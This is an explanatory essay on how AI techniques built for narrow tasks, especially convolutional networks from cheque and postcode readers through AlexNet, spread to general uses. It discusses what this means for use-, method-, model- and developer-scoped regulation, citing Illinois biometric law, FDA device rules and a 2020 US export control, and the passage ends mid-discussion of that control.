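# How AI techniques built for narrow applications became general capabilities, and what this means for regulation

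## Techniques, capabilities and the targets of regulation

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do things like recognise faces, translate sentences or write programs. Engineers build most current systems from a fairly small set of techniques, which are reusable ways of building or training a system. Researchers developed several of the important techniques each for a single job, such as reading handwritten digits, translating between languages or helping to transcribe speech. The same techniques now underlie systems that do all of these jobs and many others. Lawmakers who want rules for AI therefore have to choose what the rules apply to: the job a system does, how it was built, the properties of the finished model, or the company behind it. The choice matters most when a technique moves from one job to another, because a rule written for the first job may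 not cover the second.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A network that recognizes digits, for example, takes in an image as a list of pixel values. The first layer multiplies these values by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer produces a score for each of the ten digits. Two networks with the same arrangement of layers, or architecture, can do entirely different things if their weights differ.

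Training is the search for good weights. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, set out a recipe that in outline still holds. Someone collects a training set, which in the simplest case consists of inputs with the correct answer attached. A loss function E measures how far the network's outputs fall from those answers. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for each weight w, how E would change if that weight moved slightly, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers E:

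new w = old w − ε × ∂E/∂w

Here ε sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times. A network can score well on its training examples by fitting their quirks, so developers judge it on a test set of examples kept out of training. LeCun and colleagues give the gap between the test and training error rates as approximately k(h/P)^α, where P is the number of training examples, h is the capacity of the network (roughly, how complicated a pattern it can fit), k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. More data narrows the gap and more capacity widens it, so a bigger network generally needs more examples.

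Supervised learning is learning from labelled examples. Self-supervised learning needs no labelling because the answers are already in the data. For example, the program hides a word in a sentence and the network has to predict it. Reinforcement learning works by trial and reward, without correct answers to learn from. After a long first round of training, called pretraining, developers can also fine-tune a network by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose.

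Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the 1990s, researchers at AT&T trained a network to recognise characters on bank cheques. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* reports that the network had 401,000 connections and an initial training set of 500,000 images. A common rule of thumb is about six operations per connection per image, which gives roughly 10^12 operations for one pass through those images and 10^14 for a hundred passes. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays an estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, about a trillion times the hundred-pass figure.

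### Four layers in a cheque reader

The AT&T network is a convenient example because its makers documented all four layers, from an idea to its use in a bank's back office. People who argue about regulating "AI" often have different layers in mind.

The technique is the convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input. Each unit in the first layer takes in a patch of five by five pixels, and all the units in a group share one set of weights, so a detector for the end of a pen stroke works anywhere in the image. This method is not specific to handwriting or money.

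The trained model is LeNet5, a convolutional network with a specific set of about 90,000 weights. It classifies an image of a single character as one of 95 printable symbols or as rubbish. A version for digits alone had 60,000 weights. Because LeNet5 was trained on images of characters, it is useful only for reading them.

LeNet5 is one component of the product, a cheque-reading machine that NCR sold to banks. Other software first has to find the amount on the cheque, which is difficult because business cheques have no standard layout and also carry dates, serial numbers and "not to exceed" figures. A second module cuts the amount into pieces of ink, and LeNet5 scores each piece. A grammar of well-formed amounts then discards impossible readings. The program picks the best remaining reading and rejects the cheque if confidence in that reading is too low.

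A bank began using the system to read its customers' cheques in June 1996. Banks had determined that such a machine would pay for itself if it could read half of the cheques with less than 1% error and leave the rest to human operators. The system read 50% correctly, rejected 49% and got 1% wrong. It was soon reading millions of cheques, though LeCun and colleagues give the rate as both millions a month and millions a day in the same paper.

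The 1% error rate, which is the number a customer would care about, depends on the machine's rejection threshold as well as on the network. If NCR had lowered the confidence below which the machine rejects a cheque, the same weights would have read more cheques and misread more of them. Someone testing the machine on real cheques would have found this quickly, but could not have found it by inspecting the model alone. *AI as Normal Technology* separates methods and capabilities from products and applications, and both from adoption, and stresses a "big gap between models and products". In the cheque reader, that gap includes most of the engineering described above and all of the human fallback.

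### Two kinds of spillover

A capability is something a system can do, whether or not anyone intended it. Capability spillover happens when a technique or training run meant for one application produces capabilities in others. This can happen in two distinct ways.

In the first, people reuse the technique and train a new model for each job. Convolutional networks had already spread this way by 1998. LeCun and colleagues list machine-printed text, handwriting on pen computers and face recognition among their applications, and a one-dimensional variant had been used to recognise speech sounds and spoken words and to verify signatures. Each application needed its own data and training run, and the signature checker could not recognise a face. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) describe this as normal for what they call task-specific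 AI, where a new task usually means building the model again from scratch. They say engineers can sometimes adapt an old model with a little new data, but starting over is usually more straightforward for systems that make predictions. A January 2024 commentary from Brookings, the Washington think tank, makes the same point with a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. It is hard to imagine anyone using such a model to rank coffee shops or draft emails.

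In the second kind of spillover, one trained model does jobs for which nobody trained it. Such models usually come from self-supervised learning on a very large body of text. Predicting missing words in arbitrary sentences is a task that is narrow in form, but a network that does it well has to build some internal representation of how words relate to each other, and that representation is useful for many other tasks. Wang and colleagues leave open whether it amounts to representing meaning. One such model can write a children's story, draft a legal document or help with code, and the risks of these uses have little in common. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes these models as a change from AI as an application to AI as a technology that users configure to specific uses. They are general-purpose models, a term for which the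 EU's AI Act has its own legal definition. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out that capabilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably during training, and that it therefore makes little sense to impose requirements before training on systems defined by the capabilities they will have afterwards.

Fine-tuning falls between the two. It resembles the first kind because it produces a modified model for a particular job, but most of the ability comes from the underlying model. Someone can fine-tune that model without knowing how it was built, and without its original developers knowing.

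This difference has practical consequences for regulation. Suppose a city requires an audit of any tool that screens job applicants. If the technique spreads by the first route, a company has to gather hiring data, train a screening model and sell it as a screening tool. The rule then applies to a new product, and its seller can say what it is for. If the ability arrives by the second route, there is no new product, because a manager can paste forty CVs into a chat assistant the firm already pays for and ask which ten look best. Brookings adds that the model might also summarise interviewers' notes, while candidates use it for their cover letters and their former bosses use it for references. Only some of these uses are plainly hiring decisions.

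A rule about hiring can still work in the second case. If it binds the employer as well as the vendor, it covers the manager with the forty CVs, since an employer who discriminates with a chat assistant has still discriminated. But inspectors lose the chance to examine a purpose-built product before it is used.

### Four kinds of rule

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argues that legislators should not try to regulate "AI" as such, because every definition of the term includes harmless systems. In Schuett's view, they should instead specify the source of the risk, which could be how a system is made, what it is used for or what it can do. Rules can also target the company behind the system, which makes four kinds of rule relevant here.

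A use-scoped rule depends on the application or intended purpose, such as San Francisco's ban on face recognition by its police. A method-scoped rule depends on the technique. An example would be a law covering every system trained by reinforcement learning, for which Schuett supplies a sample definition. A model-scoped rule depends on properties of the trained model, such as its capabilities or training compute. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with a total of more than 10^26 operations. A developer-scoped rule depends on the company's size or activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose one for companies that spend at least $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI.

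These rules would have treated the cheque reader differently. A use-scoped rule on automated payment processing would have covered it from its first day in the bank, along with whatever replaced it, whether or not the replacement used a neural network. A method-scoped rule on convolutional networks would have covered it together with the face recognisers and the pen computers. The Californian threshold would have excluded it by a factor of about a trillion. The $1 billion trigger would also have excluded it, however large AT&T was, because it counts only spending on models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks.

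Legislators can also combine triggers, as in Schuett's example of a rule for police face recognition systems based on supervised learning. Schuett considers such combinations better than any single criterion. Rules based only on techniques are precise, but they cover game-playing programs as well as dangerous systems and may go out of date when engineers change methods. Rules based on capabilities stay current longer, but they also group unlike things together, since an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects. Rules based on applications are the most closely tied to the harm, but their weakness, according to Schuett, is that new applications will almost certainly appear.

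Most early AI rules applied to specific uses of AI. This made sense when each model did one task, because a rule about the task was in effect a rule about the model too. For years before ChatGPT, as Wang and colleagues recount, regulators dealt with systems that helped decide who got a job, a loan, a flat or a public benefit. Existing law already governed those decisions. Although the systems differed technically, they served the same function and so raised the same concerns about discrimination and lack of explanation. They were also fairly easy to test, because the developer had a defined task, an auditor could hold back some cases with known outcomes, and a second auditor with the same data could reproduce the result.

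General-purpose models break that last link, but it doesn't follow that the law should target the model. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate use cases and impacts. They argue that a general-purpose model has no single purpose from which to derive a rule, so a regulator who targets it must rely mostly on technical measurements such as size and compute, which are often poor proxies for harm. The legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, whom Schuett quotes, argue similarly that the law should prohibit unsafe driving rather than settle whether a car with autonomous features is a robot. The best target remains disputed, particularly in the United States.

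### General-purpose technologies and Collingridge's dilemma

Well before there were general-purpose AI models, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General purpose technologies: 'Engines of growth'?* (1995) used the term "general-purpose technology" for one that spreads through much of the economy, keeps improving, and makes invention more productive in the industries that adopt it. Their examples included the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. Invention in those industries also encourages improvements to the technology itself. Better motors encourage factories to redesign their machinery, and the redesigned machinery creates more reason to improve motors. Much of what a general-purpose technology eventually does therefore depends on inventions that other people have yet to make, in industries that its inventors may know nothing about.

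The economists' term "general-purpose technology" is easily confused with "general-purpose model". A technique can be general in the economic sense while every model built with it remains narrow. Electric motors, for example, are widely used, but the one in a washing machine serves only to wash clothes. Convolutional networks in 1998 were more like electric motors than like chat assistants.

If a technique's later uses depend on other people's later inventions, a regulator who acts early cannot foresee many of them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a sentence reproduced in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is apparent,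 change has become expensive and slow. Part of the reason is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it come together to resist control.

Collingridge proposed several remedies for the difficulty of controlling technology, the best known of which is to prefer decisions that can be corrected later. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling argue that the literature on responsible innovation undervalues the others, such as keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. They also take from Collingridge the idea that knowledge of a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when nobody yet understands the technology at hand. This is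 a reason to look at how earlier AI techniques spread.

Of the four layers, the dilemma is hardest for techniques, because rules about them have to come early to make much difference, when least is known. Rules about uses can wait for the use to appear. San Francisco could stop its police from using face recognition without anyone having to give up convolutional networks. A rule about uses may lose little by being written late, provided that society can tolerate the harm in the meantime and that there is still a recognisable use to regulate. Whether those conditions hold depends on how techniques become general. Those built for reading digits, translating sentences, transcribing speech and playing games may have outgrown those jobs through a series of new products, which a rule about uses could have covered one by one, or through new abilities that appeared inside models people were already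 using. It also matters whether anyone could have told beforehand which it would be.

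## Convolutional networks and image recognition

The convolutional network in AT&T's cheque reader began as a postcode reader. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained an early version at AT&T's Bell Laboratories on digits from real American mail. Contractors for the US Postal Service had already found the postcode on each envelope and cut it into separate digits, which was some of the hardest work. The network only had to identify each digit. The researchers chose this task because it had great practical value and was fairly simple for a vision problem, with black and white pixels and ten possible answers.

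Their data were 9,298 handwritten digits from envelopes that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office, plus 3,349 printed digits in 35 fonts. They trained the network on 7,291 of the handwritten digits and 2,549 of the printed ones and kept the rest for testing. The details of the design suggest that it could be used for more than reading digits, although the abstract describes the architecture as "specifically designed for the task".

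### Receptive fields, shared weights and subsampling

In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer takes in every pixel. Le Cun and colleagues instead gave each unit a local receptive field, which is a patch of five by five pixels. If x(i, j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, the unit whose patch starts at that pixel computes

y(i, j) = f(b + Σ w(m, n) × x(i + m, j + n))

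The sum runs over the 25 pixels of the patch, so m and n each go from 0 to 4. The 25 weights w and the bias b are adjustable numbers, and the function f squashes the result into a fixed range.

The weights and the bias are the same for every i and j, which is called weight sharing. This is equivalent to sliding a single unit across the image and recording its output at each position. The grid of outputs is called a feature map. If the weights respond to the end of a pen stroke, the map shows where in the image strokes end. When the digit moves two pixels to the right, the pattern in the map moves with it and otherwise stays the same.

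The first layer had four feature maps, each for a different feature and each with 24 rows of 24 units, or 576 units per map. Because the units in a map shared their weights, each map needed 26 weights, counting the bias, and the whole layer needed 104. If every unit had its own weights for its own patch, one map would need 576 × 26 = 14,976. If every unit were also connected to the whole input, which was 28 by 28 pixels including a blank border, one map would need 576 × 785 = 452,160.

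A second layer then subsamples each feature map by averaging blocks of two by two units, so a map of 24 by 24 shrinks to 12 by 12. This deliberately discards some information about each feature's exact position. In their 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues give the example of a seven, which has the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. The exact positions vary from writer to writer, so a network that relied on them would make more mistakes. In the postcode reader, a second set of feature maps detected combinations of the first features, a second subsampling layer followed, and ten output units scored the digits. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights.

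After 30 passes through the training data, which took about three days on a workstation, the network misread 3.4% of the test set. All the errors were on handwritten digits, so the rate for handwriting alone was about 4.6%. Two people who tried the same handwritten digits got 2.5% wrong on average. To bring its error down to 1%, the network had to reject 9% of the handwritten digits. The 9% figure is slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the test set. On the other hand, they traced about half of the errors to digits damaged in the cutting stage, and another quarter to wrong labels.

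### How much the architecture mattered

LeCun had tested the value of these constraints in a smaller experiment, described in *Generalization and Network Design Strategies* (1989). The data came from twelve examples of each digit, drawn with a computer mouse. LeCun shifted each drawing to four horizontal positions, which gave 480 images, and picked 320 at random for training and 160 for testing. All five networks learned the training images perfectly, but their accuracy on the test images varied widely.

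| Network | Connections | Independent weights | Correct on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| One fully connected hidden layer | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Two hidden layers with local patches | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Local patches, weights shared in the first layer | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Local patches, weights shared in both layers | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

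The best network had the most connections and the fewest weights. However, the test favored it, because LeCun made the images by shifting drawings sideways and then split them at random. Most test images were therefore shifted copies of a drawing in the training set, and a network with shared weights tolerates shifts by design. The experiment is good evidence that a correct assumption can replace extra examples, but weak evidence of how much such an assumption would help on real handwriting.

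At the same conference as the postcode paper, Martin and Pittman reported nearly the opposite. They trained networks on digits scanned from bank cheques and on hand-printed letters, and found that, given a large training set, the layout and size of the network had "surprisingly little effect on generalization". When they had to classify every character, their networks typically got 4–5% wrong, similar to the postcode reader's error rate on handwriting.

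The two findings are compatible, because enough training examples will narrow the gap between training and test error whatever the network's layout. Built-in assumptions therefore help most when examples are scarce, as they were for most image problems in 1989 and still are for many medical ones.

### Why the design worked beyond digits

The architecture rests on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a feature worth detecting in one place is worth detecting elsewhere. Neither assumption is specific to digits. In a photograph of a street, neighbouring pixels mostly belong to the same object, edges and corners mark where objects end, and a car has much the same features on either side of the road. A fully connected network does not use this structure. LeCun and colleagues point out that such a network would train just as well if someone rearranged the pixels of every image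 in the same way, although no person could read the result.

The postcode reader was specific to digits mainly in its ten outputs and its weights, which were learned in training. The same design could do another visual task if it was given different outputs and trained on different data. Older recognition systems relied on hand-written feature detectors, which engineers had to redo for each new problem. Convolutional networks became general because most of what was specific to a task came from the data rather than the program. They do not suit every kind of data, though. The columns in a table of loan applications can come in any order, so neighbouring columns have no special relationship that a network could use.

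The inventors expected wider use from the start. The postcode paper ends by reporting preliminary results on letters and suggesting that the method extends directly to larger tasks. LeCun and Bengio, in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, apply the same reasoning to spoken words, which vary in speed, pitch and intonation much as handwriting varies in size and slant. Someone who read these papers in the 1990s could have predicted that the technique would spread to other tasks, but it would have been much harder to predict when it would work on ordinary photographs, or who would use it and for what.

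### The slack years and AlexNet

Cheque reading was a commercial success. By one estimate, NCR's machines were reading 20 million cheques a day by 2001, about a tenth of all those written in the United States. But convolutional networks were little used in the rest of computer vision for more than a decade. Rival methods such as support vector machines did about as well on digits, and most vision researchers preferred to design their feature detectors by hand.

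LeCun kept applying convolutional networks to harder problems. LeCun (2005), in a talk on recognising objects by shape under changing viewpoints, lighting and clutter, complained that relying on colour and texture would only "sweep the real problems under the rug". Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, urged researchers to look for learning methods that could handle vision, hearing, reasoning and control. Many of their colleagues were unconvinced, and the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

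*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, published by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton in 2012 and reprinted in 2017, changed how researchers in the field viewed neural networks. ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs from the web, which online workers sorted into roughly 22,000 categories. An annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. Each entry could make five guesses per image, and the top-5 error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The Toronto team's entry, now known as AlexNet, had a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

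The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also been trained on the larger ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest images got 18.2%. Since the runner-up also averaged several classifiers, the technique's advantage was, if anything, clearer than the two headline figures suggest. Even so, the network's first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time on an earlier version of the contest.

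AlexNet used the same local receptive fields, shared weights, subsampling and backpropagation as the postcode reader. The main change was scale. AlexNet had 60 million weights, compared with the postcode reader's 2,578, and more than a hundred times as many training images. It trained for five to six days on two graphics chips made for video games. Running one image through the network takes about 1.4 billion operations, and training on that image takes about three times as many. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which comes to roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. This is several thousand times the estimate for the cheque reader, but about a two-hundred-millionth of the threshold in California's vetoed bill. A compute threshold near that level would not have covered AlexNet, even though AlexNet revived the field.

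The team also improved the training method. They replaced the squashing function with max(0, x), which in one test let a network reach the same training error six times faster. During training, they used dropout, which randomly switched off half the units in certain layers so that units could not rely too heavily on one another. They also cropped and mirrored the photographs to make more examples. These improvements mattered, but the team gives most weight to data and computation, and in the epilogue calls the labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

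A specialist could have seen the change coming about a year ahead. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had used graphics chips to train a convolutional network 60 times faster than on an ordinary processor, and their networks won four image competitions between May 2011 and September 2012. But a legislator who had asked computer vision researchers in 2008 would probably have heard that neural networks were a dead end. After 2012 the direction was much easier to predict. The AlexNet team expected faster chips and bigger datasets to improve the results, and by 2015 better hardware, deeper networks and other advances had cut the error rate by a further factor of three.

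### Faces, medical scans and satellite images

The last hidden layer of AlexNet turns each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers. AlexNet's developers found that photographs with similar lists tended to show similar things, such as dogs in different poses, even when their pixels had little in common. Face recognition can work the same way. A network turns each face into a list of numbers, often called a template, and a program compares the lists to estimate whether two pictures show the same person.

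Facebook researchers presented such a system, DeepFace, in 2014. They trained it on about four million photographs of some 4,000 people, and it judged whether two pictures showed the same person with 97.35% accuracy on a standard test, close to the human score. They dropped weight sharing in some of its later layers because their software first turned every face to the front. The eyes were then always in about the same place, and an eye detector was useful only there. The assumption behind weight sharing was general enough for convolutional networks to work on faces, and engineers could drop it where it no longer held.

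In 2016, Google researchers took a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on about 128,000 photographs of retinas to detect diabetic eye disease. Later work at Google found that pretraining on ImageNet often made little difference to accuracy on medical images, which suggests that the architecture and training method mattered more than what the network had learned from ImageNet. Stanford researchers used convolutional networks to estimate poverty in five African countries from satellite images. Such images also have military uses, and in 2020 the US government restricted exports of certain software for training convolutional networks to analyse them. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used convolutional networks to analyse board positions.

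Since about 2020, image Transformers have replaced convolutional networks in much of vision research. Transformers build in fewer assumptions and rely more on large datasets, so this shift is roughly what Martin and Pittman's result would suggest. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that convolutional networks could still match Transformers when given a similar training budget. Convolutional networks also remain common in cameras, phones and medical devices, where a small model trained on a modest dataset is often good enough.

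Nearly all of this spread took the first of the two routes to spillover, in which someone trains a new model for each specific purpose. Rules that apply to specific uses ought to work well in this situation.

### The Illinois biometric act

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, four years before AlexNet. Legislators were mainly thinking about fingerprints. Shops, petrol stations and school cafeterias had begun to accept payment by finger scan, and the bankruptcy of a company that ran such a system had left customers wondering what would happen to their data. But the act also covers voiceprints, eye scans and scans of "hand or face geometry". A private company must tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, and get their written consent. It may not sell the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless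 one.

The act applies when a company collects a certain kind of data, so it is use-scoped only in a broad sense. It regulates what the company does with people's faces but leaves the choice of software open. It covers a face recogniser whether or not it uses a neural network, but not a convolutional network that sorts photographs of cats.

Facebook began suggesting the names of people in users' photographs in late 2010, before AlexNet, and later moved to neural networks. Illinois users sued in 2015 under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Facebook argued that the act excludes photographs and therefore also excludes templates made from them, but the court rejected this. Facebook also argued that its software did not scan face geometry, because it learned for itself what distinguishes one face from another and did not explicitly depend on facial features. This second argument depended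 on the technique used, since "geometry" suits older programs that measured the distance between the eyes but less obviously describes a list of numbers from a trained network. In 2018 the judge left the question for a jury, but the parties settled before a trial, eventually for $650 million. In 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut the system down and delete the templates of more than a billion people.

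The act also applied to Clearview AI, a kind of business that hardly anyone had in mind in 2008. Clearview copied billions of photographs from the web and sold police a search engine that could identify a stranger from a single picture. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under the Illinois act, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide. It also agreed not to sell to Illinois police for five years.

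These are strong results for a law whose drafters knew nothing about deep convolutional networks, but the act has limits. It does not bind police forces or other state and local agencies, so it could restrict Clearview's sales but not its government customers' use of the product. It also worked slowly, after the harm had occurred. Facebook kept its templates for about a decade before deleting them, and Clearview had already built its database by the time it was sued. The act worked partly because money and deletion could repair some of this kind of harm.

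### Medical devices and intended use

American medical-device law is a purer example of a rule based on use. Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if, among other things, its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent from labels, advertising and other evidence. The definition does not depend on the technique the product uses. In 1998 the FDA approved a computer system for checking mammograms, and companies that later sold convolutional networks for reading scans came under the same law.

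In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist. In the company's trial it correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The FDA could ask for these numbers because the product had a single defined task. Developers can retrain a network after it goes on sale, so in 2022 Congress allowed makers to get certain future changes approved in advance, but the law did not need a new definition of a device.

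General-purpose models fit device regulation much less well. A patient can upload a photograph of a rash to a chat assistant and ask what it is, which is close to the job of a specialised image reader. But the company may have sold the assistant as a general helper and told users not to rely on it for diagnosis. If intended use depends on the maker's purpose, the assistant may not be a device, even if many people use it as one. This outcome has some merit, since a medical encyclopaedia is not a device either, and few people would want the FDA to approve each edition. The comparison is weaker when the product assesses a particular patient's skin.

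The FDA is still deciding how to regulate products that do count as devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), and acknowledged that they may pose "unique risks" compared with earlier AI devices (FDA, 2026). Applied Clinical Trials (2026) lists some of the differences. The devices may accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks and give different outputs for similar inputs. Many are also built on general-purpose models from other companies, and those companies vary in how much they disclose. A test like the one for IDx-DR would cover only a small part of what such a product can do.

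Under the FDA's definition, a product's intended use still determines whether it can be covered. The law firm Katten says a product must first be a device under section 201(h), and generative AI must then be integral to its output or function. The agency would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the statutory definition, which would preserve the regulatory gap for general assistants.

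For devices inside the definition, the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach". RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, quotes the agency as saying that the idea draws on how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. This is a sensible way to assess a product with too many uses to test one by one, since medical schools have the same problem with students. It also shifts regulation partly from a system's use towards its capabilities. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The law firm Covington (2026) reads the FDA's paper as keeping the existing standard of evidence for safety and effectiveness, so the proposal would mainly change how companies meet it.

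None of this is policy yet. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies submitted hundreds of responses. The agency intends to use them to develop future guidance. MedTech Dive reports that consumer tools are multiplying, while no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

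## The 2020 US export control on satellite-image software

In January 2020 the US government issued a rule that, unlike the Illinois biometric act and American device law, named a technique. It required a licence to export certain software for training convolutional networks on satellite and aerial images. The rule thus defined what it covered by both method and use, the kind of combination that Schuett prefers to any single criterion.

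The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. It keeps a list of controlled items and gives each one a classification number, which determines the destinations that need a licence. Goods that are covered by the Export Administration Regulations but not on the list are designated EAR99 and can go to most countries without a licence. The 2020 rule created classification 0D521 for a single kind of software. From 6 January, the day of publication, exporters needed a licence to send it anywhere except Canada. The bureau reviewed applications case by case, and the only exemption was for exports by or to US government agencies.

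### The four conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) applied to software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional network to analyse geospatial images and point clouds, which are sets of measured points such as a laser scanner produces. The software also had to do all of the following:

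1. give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to produce positive samples (which show the object) and negative samples (which do not);
2. normalise the scale, colour and rotation of the positive samples, so that their pixels vary less;
3. train the network on the samples to detect the object;
4. use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns.

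Rotation matters in images taken from above because a vehicle can point in any direction, whereas in a street photograph it is nearly always the right way up. Weight sharing helps a convolutional network recognise objects that have shifted position but doesn't help with rotation, so engineers have to handle rotation separately, for example by turning every sample to face the same way.

Suppose a company sells three programs. In the first, an analyst draws boxes around a dozen missile launchers in satellite images. The program rotates and rescales the boxed clippings, trains a convolutional network on them and searches a whole province for more launchers. The second is a scripted version with no graphical interface, which takes a folder of clippings that the customer has already labelled. The third keeps the interface but replaces the convolutional network with an image Transformer, an architecture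 that Google researchers introduced later in 2020.

| | Full program | Scripted version | Transformer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface for picking samples | Yes | No | Yes |
| Normalises the samples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trains a deep convolutional network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matches rotational patterns with that network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs a licence under 0D521 | Yes | No | No |

All three products find missile launchers. The scripted version falls outside the rule because it lacks the component with the least military value, which a competent programmer could add. The Transformer version falls outside because the field adopted a newer architecture, even if nobody was trying to avoid the rule. The rule might still cover some Transformers, because they use convolutional layers to prepare the image and the rule did not define "deep convolutional neural network".

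A rule on software that finds objects in satellite images by any method would have covered all three. It would also have covered programs that count solar panels, survey crops or look for flooded houses, because the user chooses which objects to mark. The technical conditions kept most of that software out of the rule, but they also limited the rule to one method of finding objects.

### How broad was it?

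Export lawyers disagreed about how narrow the rule was. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) called 0D521 the first dual-use export control written explicitly for a kind of AI software, and warned that it could be "quite broad" depending on how officials read its terms. The regulations did not define "geospatial", which could mean only images from satellites and surveillance aircraft, or any data tied to a location, including laser scans from cars and perhaps a panoramic phone video with GPS data. If "rotational pattern" meant only that a program could compare views of an object from different angles, the rule might cover much ordinary image recognition.

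SPIE, a professional society for optics, raised the same problem in its public comment. SPIE's *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* names two research designs with built-in rotation handling, RotEqNet and Harmonic Networks, that a broad reading of the rule could cover. The society thought the government probably had only aerial images in mind, but worried that later officials might read the rule differently. It also pointed to evidence that countries outside the main export-control agreement might already have software that exceeded the rule's limits. If so, the rule would reduce American companies' sales but have very little effect on foreign armies.

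Flicker, Dayanim and Hutchison (2020), in *New Export Regulations on AI Software Could Signal Narrow Approach*, took the opposite view, arguing that "specially designed" excludes software that could do this job but was developed for something else. A law-firm note, Mondaq's *Commerce Zooms In On AI Software For Geospatial Imagery Analysis*, cautions that the phrase has a broad legal definition that can sometimes include software merely capable of the use.

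The narrow reading seems right for most products, because a program had to meet every condition. Software that steers a car, for example, does not usually ask the driver to pick out training samples. But companies had to decide this themselves on the day the rule appeared, and a mistake could have consequences even inside the United States, because American export law treats showing source code to a foreign national as an export. Akin Gump pointed out that an engineer on a work visa might now need a licence to receive source code for software they had created.

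### The case for acting quickly

In 2018 Congress told the Commerce Department to identify and control emerging technologies. The department's first list of candidates had 14 broad categories, including AI and machine learning, and companies feared sweeping restrictions. The 0D521 control was much narrower, and Flicker and colleagues hoped it foreshadowed "a more targeted and restrained approach".

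The bureau also imposed the control under a 2012 procedure rather than the 2018 law. The procedure allows an immediate control if the Commerce, Defense and State departments agree that an item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. Akin Gump suspected that the bureau avoided the 2018 law because that law requires a published proposal and comments before a control takes effect. The bureau argued that national security required the control at once, but it did not explain what the threat was. It took comments until 6 March, after the control had taken effect.

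This is a reasonable argument for narrow controls as well as fast ones. Officials who impose a control overnight, without hearing from the people affected, will do less damage if the control is narrow. According to Akin Gump, such items usually come to officials' attention when a company asks the government how to classify a product, which may be why the four conditions read like a description of one particular program.

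### The Wassenaar proposal and the end of the control

A control imposed under the 2012 procedure lasts one year. The bureau can extend it twice, by a year each time, but only if the government has proposed it to the relevant international body. In this case that was the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The requirement is meant to stop purely American controls from lasting for years, because they have little effect when buyers can get equivalent software from a French or Japanese company.

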